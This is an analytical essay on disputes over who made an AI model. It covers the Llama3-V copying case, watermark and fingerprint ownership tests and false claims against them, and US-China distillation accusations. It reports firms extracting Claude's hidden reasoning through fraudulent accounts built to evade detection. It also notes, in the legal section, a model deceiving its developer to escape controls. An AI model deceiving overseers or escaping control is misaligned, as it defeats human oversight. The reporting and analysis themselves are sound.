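On 29 May 2024, Stanford undergraduates Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, with Mustafa Aljadery of the University of Southern California, announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images as well as text. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, they claimed it cost under $500 to train and performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their announcement quickly drew more than 300,000 views, Global Times reported.

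A GitHub user called pzc163 soon pointed out that Llama3-V closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. The code was nearly the same, and the two models gave many of the same answers, including wrong ones. Aljadery replied that Llama3-V predated MiniCPM's public release and had borrowed only a tokenizer from another project. The tokenizer undermined this defence, according to *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, Java Tech Enthusiast's republished summary of the evidence. The team said that it came from an earlier MiniCPM model, but the files appeared to come from version 2.5, whose tokenizer differs in size and content.

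Comparing the weights would not have easily settled the matter. Both teams said they had built on Meta's Llama 3, so some weights could match even if neither team had copied the other. ModelBest had better evidence. Its chief scientist, Liu Zhiyuan, revealed that MiniCPM had an experimental ability to read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts written on strips of bamboo more than 2,200 years ago. Liu explained that the training images were recent scans that the team had annotated and not yet published, according to Koolearn (2024), a Chinese education site. On 2 June ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could read the slips too, China Daily reported.

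Java Tech Enthusiast reports that in a test on 1,000 images of the slips, the two models gave the same answer for 87% of them. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and both were wrong on 182 images. If the mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 46. If all the figures describe the same 1,000 images, both models were right on 752, so the other 118 identical answers must have been identical mistakes. Faded characters are hard for any model, which explains some of the overlap, but not why two models would misread characters in the same way so often.

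In another experiment, adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. This fits the theory that Llama3-V was a slightly altered copy of MiniCPM, but the result is less informative because a little noise barely changes how any model behaves.

The bamboo slips also showed which model came first, which a similarity score cannot do. Either team could have demonstrated the ability to read them, but only ModelBest could explain where it came from and produce the scans. Distillation is unlikely, because Llama3-V's makers would have had to know about an unannounced ability and collect MiniCPM's answers to pictures of ancient bamboo. But the argument relies on Liu's word that nobody outside the project had the training images.

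Sharma and Garg wrote on 2 June that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. They apologised on X the next day and took the model down. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* quoted Sharma as saying that Aljadery had written the code and had not answered their request for the training code and proof of originality. The two students said they had mainly helped to promote the model, so two of the three people who had publicly claimed Llama3-V did not know how it had been made. Their apology is believable on the main point because it embarrassed them, though blaming an absent colleague was in their interest.

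As Plagiarism Today noted, MiniCPM's licence would have let the team reuse the model if they had given credit, so the false claim gained them only prestige. The claim was also very easy to expose because MiniCPM's files were public. Yang, Hu and Wang report in *98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋* that ModelBest's technology chief, Zeng Guoyang, said the company first heard of the copying from GitHub users.

### How an ownership test is supposed to work

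ModelBest was lucky that its model had an unusual, unannounced ability. Researchers have designed tests that any owner can prepare in advance. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most of these tests share, in which an accuser claims that a suspect's model is a copy of the accuser's own and a judge decides.

The accuser first prepares a set of test inputs, each paired with a response that the accuser's model gives and unrelated models should not. For a model that labels pictures, one input might be a photo of a cat with the label "ship". The accuser can train the model to give these odd responses, which makes a watermark, or can look for inputs on which the unchanged model already behaves distinctively, which makes a fingerprint.

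The accuser then publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the accuser's name, the model, the inputs and the responses. Nobody can work out the contents from the code, and the accuser cannot change them later without breaking the match. A trusted service or a public bulletin board records the date. If a dispute arises, the judge checks four things:

1. The accuser's model gives the registered responses.
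2. The suspect's model gives them too.
3. The inputs and responses match the commitment.
4. The accuser's commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect made one.

For the first two checks, the judge calculates a score:

score = inputs that get the registered response ÷ all inputs

The score must exceed a threshold that the judge must set before receiving any claims. Setting it at the highest score among some unrelated models makes false claims easy, while setting it at the lowest score among some known copies may let a thief avoid detection by slightly altering a copy. Liu and colleagues consider the average over both groups the most sensible threshold in practice.

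The date prevents the simplest fraud, in which somebody invents a key to fit a model they have already inspected. *MeMark* (2026) reports a trial in which a claimant who could inspect a model before choosing a key found one that matched on all 32 bits, without changing any weights. If the bits of an unrelated model were like coin tosses, a key chosen beforehand would match all 32 about once in 4.3 billion tries. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) explains how the fraud works for language models. Each test question has two possible answers, and a claimant who has already seen the model's answer can define it as the correct one.

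The date can also work against a real owner who never registered its model. A thief who registers a stolen copy could pass all four checks against the original developer, because the developer's model matches the stolen copy and has no earlier date. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

### Why a dishonest accuser can win

Liu and colleagues found that an accuser could win against an independently made model even with dated commitments. The checks depend on only copies giving the registered responses, but none of them tests whether this is true, and the accuser chooses the inputs. Models trained for the same task share some weaknesses, so a picture altered to fool one of them often fools others. If an accuser registers such pictures, the claim may also match independent models trained later.

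Liu and colleagues tried this against six schemes. Their targets were Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, and classifiers they had trained on two standard picture collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the scores for CIFAR-10 and Rekognition in per cent. The brackets show the mixed threshold first, then the strict one, which is based on known copies. In the CIFAR-10 results shown, the accuser's model differed from the target in both design and training data.

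| Scheme | Type | Score on CIFAR-10 | Score on Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Watermark | 94.3 (29.0, 48.0) | 68.4 (42.4, 59.0) |
| EWE | Watermark | 69.3 (32.9, 64.0) | 68.0 (2.9, 2.0) |
| Li | Watermark | 94.3 (61.5, 100) | 68.4 (55.5, 56.0) |
| DAWN | Watermark | 69.3 (38.5, 76.0) | 68.0 (26.0, 45.0) |
| Lukas | Fingerprint | 94.3 (57.5, 87.0) | 68.4 (28.5, 36.0) |
| Dataset inference | Fingerprint | 100 (81.4, 72.8) | 99.9 (14.1, 8.2) |

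Dataset inference has a different kind of score, which measures how differently a model treats the accuser's training data and other data.

Every false claim beat the mixed threshold, including those on ImageNet. At the strict threshold, the claims in the table succeeded against all six schemes on Rekognition and four of the six on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues name only Li's scheme as an exception, but DAWN's score of 69.3 on CIFAR-10 also falls short of the required 76.

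Even with an honest accuser, two of the schemes could give an unrelated model a higher score than a real copy, so no threshold could separate the two groups. With dataset inference on CIFAR-10, an unrelated model could score 90 while a real copy scored 72.8. With EWE on the face pictures used for the Rekognition test, the highest-scoring unrelated model scored 3.7 and the lowest-scoring copy scored 2.0.

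The accuser did not need a particularly good model. On CIFAR-10, a model that labelled 75% of pictures correctly was enough to beat every mixed threshold against a target that labelled 86.3% correctly. However, the accuser's data had to be similar to the target's training data, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely.

These were all image models, but some fingerprints for language models have a similar weakness. *SELF* (2025) describes a false claim that succeeded against HuRef, a fingerprint that depends partly on the text fed to the model. Carefully chosen text made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look derived from Meta's Llama 2 7B, although the two are unrelated. If a test uses only the weights, like those that Zhu and colleagues ran on miqu, an accuser has no inputs to choose, but the judge needs the suspect model's weights.

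### What it costs to stop false claims

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several unrelated models and try the accuser's inputs on them. If the test flags these models as stolen too, the judge rejects the claim. Training them would be affordable for small image classifiers but extremely expensive for large language models. A dishonest accuser could also probe the judge's models and adjust the inputs until the test no longer flags those models, so the judge would have to charge for disputes or limit their number.

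The judge could instead choose the test inputs. The judge can wait to do this for a fingerprint until somebody makes a claim, but a watermark would require every developer to involve the judge before releasing each model, even though most models never cause a dispute. The method does not work for dataset inference, where the accuser could manipulate the training data beforehand, or for DAWN, which takes its inputs from customers' queries. DAWN's customers could sign their queries to prove that the accuser had not altered them, but signing adds overhead, and a customer might collude with the accuser.

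A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the rules would protect against false claims less than it seems. With a watermark, the accuser could choose misleading inputs before the steps that the proof covers. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the model's entire training, which would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

Honest developers could also train their models to resist misleading pictures. On CIFAR-10 this cut the score of a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it made training 3 to 30 times longer and lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. A score of 32.5% would still slightly exceed the mixed threshold for Adi's scheme.

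### FIT-Print

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes false claims harder by fixing in advance what the fingerprint must look like. Many earlier fingerprinting methods only compare two models' responses to the same pictures, so an accuser can register pictures so easy that all good models respond alike. Shao and colleagues tried this on ModelDiff, one of these earlier methods, with models that recognise dog breeds. The measured distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average distance of 0.108 between a model and its real copies.

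With FIT-Print, the developer chooses a pattern of 256 bits, such as a logo on a 16-by-16 grid, then adjusts the test pictures until the model's responses produce that pattern. In one version, each bit depends on whether the model responds similarly to a picture and a slightly altered copy of it. In the other, the developer divides a picture into 256 patches, and each bit depends on how hiding one patch affects the model's certainty. The developer registers the model, the pictures and the pattern with a trusted verifier, who records the date.

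To test a suspect model, the verifier runs the pictures through it and counts the wrong bits. Shao and colleagues accept a match if the error rate is below 0.316, which allows at most 80 wrong bits. If an unrelated model's bits were like coin tosses, about 128 would be wrong, and the probability of a false match would be

Σ C(256, d) / 2²⁵⁶, summed over d = 0 to 80

which is just under one in a billion.

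The FIT-Print paper tested both versions of its method on four image classifiers and 12 models derived from each by copying, fine-tuning or pruning it, imitating its outputs, or retraining it for a new task. Both versions recognised all 48 derived models. The paper also compared each original with the 36 models derived from the other three. Neither version wrongly matched any of these 144 unrelated pairs, while SAC, an earlier method, wrongly matched 39.6% of them.

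Shao and colleagues then acted as the dishonest developer, using unrelated models to prepare pictures whose pattern might carry over to other people's models. The error rates on unrelated models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. This makes sense, because it is much harder to make other models reproduce a particular 256-bit pattern than to make them give the same easy answer.

The results are encouraging, but Shao and colleagues devised the attack on their own method, and somebody else may find a better one. They acknowledge having no formal proof that FIT-Print resists false claims. The one-in-a-billion figure covers accidental matches, whereas a dishonest developer chooses the pictures deliberately. The margin also shrinks if the verifier sees only a model's final label for each picture. In that case the average error rate was 0.227 for derived models and 0.369 for unrelated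 ones, with the threshold at 0.316. Shao and colleagues also made fingerprints for two old language models, GPT-2 and BERT, but report no false-claim tests on them. The trusted registry does not exist yet, though they suggest that patent and copyright offices or AI regulators could run one.

### A checklist for a firm claiming leaked weights

A firm that finds a copy of its weights elsewhere can compare the file with its own, but a thief can produce a matching file too. The firm therefore needs evidence that nobody could make from the file alone. *PoLO* (2025) notes that ownership is a legal question, so even good evidence shows only who had or trained the model.

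| Evidence | What it proves | What a thief with the same file could also produce |
|---|---|---|
| A dated commitment to a hash of the weights | The claimant had the file, or at least its hash, by that date | The same commitment, with a date after the theft |
| A watermark key, registered before release and disclosed to a neutral judge | The file, or a model it derives from, carries the claimant's mark | A second watermark, or a key fitted to the file afterwards |
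| An earlier checkpoint | The claimant probably has material from before training ended | A forged checkpoint, with some effort |
| A later checkpoint | The claimant can train the file further | An equally good one |
| Knowledge of untested behaviour, with the training data behind it | The claimant knows what went into the model | The behaviour, found by running the file, but not the unpublished data |

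A dated hash is the easiest evidence to prepare, because publishing a short code takes little effort and reveals nothing about the weights. The commitment should include the firm's name, as in Liu and colleagues' scheme, so that nobody else can copy the published code and present it as their own. The firm should make the commitment as soon as it saves a checkpoint, before any customer or outside tester receives a copy. An employee could still commit to the weights before the firm does. If the leaked file has since changed, its hash won't match, but the firm can show the judge its original in private. The judge can check the original against the commitment and then compare it with the leaked weights.

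A watermark can survive changes that break a hash, but a thief may add a second one. *EmbTracker* (2026) reports that a model can carry both marks, and proposes that an authority favour the one registered first. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests asking each side for an original without any watermark. The real owner can supply one, but the thief's supposed original still carries the owner's mark. In *DeepTracer* (2025), a counterfeit mark worked only 0.89% to 11.16% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. The thief in that test had imitated the model's answers, so the result may not apply to someone who holds the weights.

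The judge should test the key on unrelated models without revealing it, and ask how many keys the firm registered. If a firm registered a million different 32-bit keys, the chance that one of them would perfectly match an unrelated model is about 1 in 4,300. Mistral said its leaked model carried a watermark, but such a claim isn't proof until a neutral party has tested the key. A fingerprint found after training is weaker evidence than a watermark because, as *iSeal* (2025) warns, anyone who can query the model may be able to extract a similar fingerprint.

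An earlier checkpoint is harder for a thief to fake because a judge can repeat the training that should lead from it to the finished model, as with Upstage's records. Liu and colleagues describe a formal version of this check called proof-of-learning. On its own, the check fails if the thief has altered the final weights even slightly. The judge could get around this by first comparing the leaked file with the firm's final model. More seriously, researchers have shown that somebody with only the finished model can forge a valid set of checkpoints for less than the original training cost. A firm should therefore commit to its checkpoints as it saves them, so that a forger would also need commitments with old dates.

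Correctly predicting how a model will behave on an untested input is weak evidence of ownership, because anyone who has the weights can try the input privately first. The prediction is stronger evidence if the firm recorded and committed to it before the leak. Otherwise, the firm should do as Liu Zhiyuan did and explain the behaviour by pointing to training material that it never published. This may mean showing a judge data it would prefer to keep private.

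*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) proposes rules for an independent auditor. Before release, each claimant commits to its key, the test, the passing score and a hash of its model, and cannot change them later. If nobody passes, if more than one claimant passes, or if the watermark contradicts other evidence about the model's history, the auditor reports an inconclusive result. A failed test does not prove that the claimant is lying, because a thief may have damaged the watermark.

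## What governments say about whose model it is

In most of the earlier cases, the statements came from companies. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments also made statements about where AI models came from, mainly about whether Chinese companies had copied Claude. A government can demand a company's records or spy on a foreign company, so it may know things that no outside researcher could find out. It may also speak for diplomatic reasons that have little to do with the model.

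### Copying answers, forwarding requests and holding the weights

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September, accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It also accused two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' work. Neither practice requires having Claude's weights.

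| Allegation | What the company would have done | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trained its own model on Claude's replies | Its training data, or Anthropic's records plus proof of who sent the requests and why |
| Forwarding | Sent customers' requests to Claude and relabelled the replies | Its server records, or customers' saved replies compared with both models |
| Possession of weights | Obtained the file that makes up a Claude model | The file itself, or a released model whose weights match it |

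Forwarding affects most directly whose model a person is using, since a customer who chose Kimi was talking to Claude. It could also mislead a researcher trying to identify a hosted model from its replies. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, spread over 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account sent an average of fewer than six a day, which would look like ordinary use. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded requests only from selected customers who were using coding tools such as Claude Code, so most tests of its service would have missed the forwarding.

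Both companies allegedly saved these exchanges for training as well. Instead of its full reasoning, Claude normally sends users a code, called a thinking signature, which Anthropic's system uses to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic reported that the companies saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Reasoning is valuable training material because a model that imitates it learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

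Anthropic did not accuse any of the seven of having Claude's weights, and the US officials' complaints were also about distillation, though some of the officials' language could easily be taken to mean that a file was stolen. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, who called Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". If anything, the fake accounts are evidence that the companies did not have the weights of the models they were querying, because with the weights they could have run Claude on their own machines and read its reasoning directly.

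### The July accusation and Moonshot's reply

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He was referring to Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released the week before, and Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) reports that Kratsios also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection.

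That detail is specific enough to suggest that Kratsios had seen some evidence, but the post did not include any. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's boss disagreed with the official account, though Nvidia has an interest in fewer limits on chip sales. In any case, evidence about the chips would show where Moonshot trained its model rather than what data it used.

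The reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, and was not a company statement. Xian pointed out on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days.

Xian's argument shows that Fable cannot be the source of most of K3's abilities, because Moonshot could not have done the main training of a model with 2.8 trillion weights in two weeks. But distillation often happens in the last stage of training, and collecting the data can be quick. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made more than 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in 14 days that same month. Moonshot would still have had to train on the material and test the result before launch, so heavy use of Fable is unlikely but some use is possible. Xian's dates also don't rule out distillation from older Claude models, which Moonshot could have carried out over months,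 and Xian did not deny that Moonshot had done this.

Shen reported a different criticism from several AI experts, who called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright point matters for whether distillation is theft, but it doesn't help decide whether Moonshot engaged in distillation.

Anthropic's report, seven weeks later, supports the broad claim that Moonshot distilled Claude better than it supports Kratsios's specific claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but wrote that the great majority of the requests in its ten-day sample went to Opus, an older and less powerful line of Claude models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it described was by Zhipu (Z.ai), which gave up because of the model's safeguards. Suppose, with invented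 figures, that there was a 40% chance Anthropic would leave out a successful distillation of Fable by Moonshot, perhaps to protect an investigation, and no chance it would report one that hadn't happened. A reader who had thought Kratsios's specific claim 50% likely should then lower that to 29%, but should become more confident that Moonshot distilled Claude in some form.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter by comparing weights, as they could for Pangu, because a model can be distilled from another without inheriting its weights. The best evidence is in Anthropic's server records and Moonshot's training data, and both are private.

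### The statements of September

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy.

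The agencies added that this was "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a hedged claim that the government knew, not that it gave directions. If the agencies were using "likely" in the US intelligence community's standard sense, it means a probability of 55% to 80%. The claim of awareness is also weak, because anybody in Beijing who had read the news since February would have known of the allegations.

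Five of the agencies' six companies are also among Anthropic's seven. This overlap may not be independent confirmation, because the agencies may have got much of their information from Anthropic and other American developers. But the agencies also named StepFun, which Anthropic did not, and Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime, which were not on the agencies' list. So either at least some of the information was separate, or the agencies and Anthropic applied different standards to it.

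China's foreign ministry replied on 9 September. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, its spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance and open cooperation, asked the United States to stop making false accusations and smearing China, and called for the two countries to work together. In Sputnik's account, Mao did not discuss any particular company or model. By 18 September China had taken a sharper tone, warning of "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

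### What each speaker stood to gain

| Speaker | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | Grounds for sanctions and export controls, and leverage in talks with China | Embarrassment if the evidence proved weak, and a worse mood before a summit |
| Anthropic | Support for restricting its competitors | An admission that its defences had failed on a large scale |
| China's diplomats | Protection for leading companies and for the account of self-reliance | Very little, since few people expect them to agree |
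| Moonshot and DeepSeek | Keeping their reputations and customers | Exposure, if they denied something that Anthropic could prove |
| China's internet regulator | Control over data leaving the country | Lending support to a US accusation |

The US government had a clear interest in the claim. A few days before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government could sanction Chinese developers if proof emerged that they had copied American models, SiliconANGLE reported. Kratsios then announced that the government had the information. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reported that an earlier State Department cable to diplomats was meant to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". A government that wants grounds for sanctions has a reason to exaggerate, but it has just as much reason to look hard for true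 evidence. Its motive is therefore a reason to ask for the evidence, not to dismiss the claim.

The timing is harder to interpret, because there were several high-level meetings that year and almost any date would have looked significant. Still, governments can use an accusation made just before a summit as leverage. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios made a similar accusation in an April memo, a month before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions. The September statements came shortly before President Xi Jinping was to visit the United States.

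Anthropic had interests both for and against making this claim. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that in February it had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Latent Space's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax* noted that the accusation came while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for stricter export controls on China, and that many people thought it hypocritical for a company that trains on other people's writing to complain. By September the figures in Anthropic's report added up to about 190 million exchanges. A company that sells secure services would rather not announce that competitors had got past its defences on that scale, which makes the claim somewhat more believable. But the large number also helped Anthropic's case for government action, so the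 claim was not entirely against its interest.

### Whether an official denial adds anything

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. It also said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported. In the passage PC Gamer quoted, the memo accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" without naming any. The embassy could hardly have checked with every AI company in China, and one company could have broken the rules even if Beijing generally respects intellectual property.

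An official denial like this barely changes a careful reader's view, because diplomats reject such charges as part of their job. If the embassy would reject a false accusation with probability 0.98 and a true one with probability 0.95, a reader who thought the accusation 60% likely would lower that only to 59%. Diplomats also have less direct knowledge than the company, so repeating its denial adds authority but no information. It may even make the company's denial slightly less informative, because a company whose government has already called a charge slander would find it awkward to admit part of it later.

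DeepSeek's own earlier denial was more useful because it made specific claims that could be false. Dawn reports that DeepSeek had said its V3 model was trained on naturally occurring text from the web, and that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI. The word "intentionally" matters because the web contains a lot of text copied from ChatGPT. The denial also covered only V3 and OpenAI, so it could be true even if DeepSeek had used Claude, or had used OpenAI's models for something later.

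A government's denial could add evidence if, for example, a regulator announced that its staff had examined K3's training data and found no text from Claude, and explained how they had searched. The company alone could not credibly supply that fact. Readers would still have to consider whether the regulator wanted to protect the company.

### An inquiry by the companies' own government

On 22 September The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating both companies. The agency licenses AI services and polices the transfer of data abroad. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) said that the agency had summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report before concentrating on these two, that it had not decided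 on any penalty, and that neither company had commented publicly. Sputnik, summarising Western reports, added that officials had questioned managers and staff at the companies' offices.

The regulator focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two companies that Anthropic accused of serving Claude's replies to their own customers. It did not focus on Alibaba, which by Anthropic's figures ran much the largest distillation campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges. Anthropic said the material those customers submitted included surveillance footage from cameras outside Chinese military facilities, a police case-management system, and working passwords from major Chinese companies. Sputnik reports that the government feared exposing military, police and business data to the United States. So the inquiry concerns the forwarding of customers' requests to Claude, and even a finding against both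 companies might leave open the question of distillation.

The regulator's investigation is better evidence than the foreign ministry's denial. The regulator can look at server records, which would show where the requests went. The ministry also had nothing to lose by rejecting the American accusation, but investigating the companies was awkward for Beijing. It gave some support to a charge that Chinese diplomats had been dismissing as false, and the regulator's decision harmed two of the country's best-known AI companies.

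But opening an inquiry doesn't establish that the claims are true. The regulator acted after reading Anthropic's report, so the inquiry is not an independent discovery, and a careful regulator would investigate an alleged leak of military data even if it doubted the story. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic’s Claims*, suggested that the inquiry might be "a bit of an olive branch" before Xi's visit. If so, Beijing had something to gain from the inquiry, which makes it weaker as a statement against interest.

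Suppose the regulator would open an inquiry with probability 0.6 if the companies had forwarded requests and 0.3 if they had not. An inquiry would then move a reader who thought forwarding 60% likely to 75%. A penalty imposed after officials had read the server records would be much stronger evidence. If its probability was 0.4 with forwarding and 0.02 without, it would move the same reader from 60% to 97%. An announcement clearing the companies would be less persuasive than a penalty, because it would suit the government. An inquiry that ended without a finding would be almost no evidence either way.

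### "Neither confirm nor deny"

A government that does not want to answer a question typically says that it can neither confirm nor deny something. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship supposedly built for deep-sea mining. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used the ship in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. After the story came out in 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the agency for records of its efforts to keep the press from publishing it. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court let agencies give this kind of answer but required them to justify it in public as fully as they could.

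Like a company's refusal to comment on rumours, the formula protects secrets only if the agency uses it every time. Suppose people ask an intelligence agency about 20 leaked models over some years, and two are its own. If it always gives the same answer, the chance that any given model is the agency's stays at 10%. If it denies making 12 of them because the rumours are silly and the denials seem harmless, the chance for each of the remaining eight rises to 25%.

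A consistent policy of refusing to confirm or deny can harm a government's other interests. For decades the US Navy refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. When New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan in 1985 for this reason, the US accepted a serious break with an ally rather than say whether the ship carried any.

Governments also have many people who can break the rule. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the same appeals court rejected a Glomar response about drone strikes because the president and other senior officials had already discussed the strikes in public. A company can tell its staff to send all questions to the press office, but an intelligence agency can't give a president that instruction.

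### Weights that a state had trained or stolen

Governments readily claim models they fund openly, as South Korea did in its contest. There is no well-known case of a government claiming or disowning leaked weights, so we can only infer what a government would say from espionage, cyber operations and terrorism, where the incentives are similar but not identical.

A government would probably refuse to comment if the weights were its own and secret. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted hacking tools that apparently came from the NSA, and the agency did not publicly confirm that they were its own. The Intercept found a 16-character string in the code that also appeared in an NSA manual from Edward Snowden's files. The string worked much like a watermark, because it linked the tools to the NSA without the agency's confirmation.

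A US agency would also struggle to use a takedown notice, because American law gives no copyright in works that federal employees produce as part of their duties. Prosecuting the leaker would mean confirming the leak. The CIA would not comment on whether the hacking tools WikiLeaks published in 2017 were genuine, but prosecutors had to show that they were in order to convict Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, in 2022. Such a charge is far better evidence than a press statement, because the government has to defend it in court and would rather not make the admission.

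A government that had stolen a company's weights would usually have even more reason to keep quiet, because an admission would help the company find and fix the security flaw. Poznansky and Perkoski (2018), in *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace*, studied why attackers sometimes take credit for cyber operations. They argue that states are most likely to do so when they want to coerce an opponent, because the victim has to know whose demand to meet. They also argue that states then take credit privately, because a public claim would make it harder for either side to back down. Political groups without a state behind them more often claim attacks publicly, to show what they can do and attract recruits. The paper supports this with case narratives, which show that the argument is plausible but not how often it holds.

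Model weights would suit a private claim unusually well, because a state could send the developer the hash of a secret weights file to compare with its own copy. The hash would prove nothing to the public, since nobody else could check it. A cautious developer could also ask for a few thousand weights from positions of its own choosing, in case somebody had stolen only the hash. Outsiders might see only that the company had suddenly gone quiet, although some developers have a legal duty to report a theft.

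A public claim could also be false. *Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) notes that more than half of terrorist attacks are never credibly claimed, and describes four kinds of deception: claiming somebody else's attack, carrying out an attack in another group's name, blaming others for an attack that has backfired, and staying silent. States have also used invented identities to leak material. In 2016 a persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone hacker who had stolen files from the US Democratic Party, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged that Russian military intelligence officers had run it.

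The comparison with terrorism is limited because claims to have trained a model are easier to test. Anyone can claim a bombing, and there may be little evidence to check the claim against. A state that falsely claimed to have trained a leaked model would have to explain why it had no early checkpoints, while the real developer could produce them. False claims of training would therefore be risky for a state that wanted prestige. Posting stolen weights under the name of an invented hacker carries no such risk, because the files can be genuine even if the hacker's whole account of how they were obtained is false.

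## Laws that oblige developers to report or to tell the truth

California, New York and the European Union have reporting rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, and US securities law has a separate rule for companies that suffer a serious hack. In California and New York, a developer has to report a leak of its model's weights only if the leak leads to a death or injury, and most of the reports that the rules require are confidential.

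### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer would have no duty to report a theft that had caused no such harm, even if the thief had posted the weights for anyone to download.

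If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the incident is reportable even without an injury, provided that it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model's escape from a company's systems by deception might therefore be reportable at once, while an employee's theft of the same model would not be reportable unless it led to injury.

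Developers must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, even this duty does not cover stolen weights that somebody is about to misuse for the first time, because the theft is not yet a critical safety incident. A court might read the duty more broadly, since the legislature asked for the law to be "liberally construed". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

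New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from 1 January 2027, has the same injury condition but a shorter deadline. A developer must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of deciding that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The legislature first passed a stricter version, the original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It would have required developers to report the theft or accidental release of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if it caused no injury. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment with lawmakers. The amended law lowers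 the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also drops a clause that treated some distilled models as frontier models and so would have given their developers a legal reason to deny distillation.

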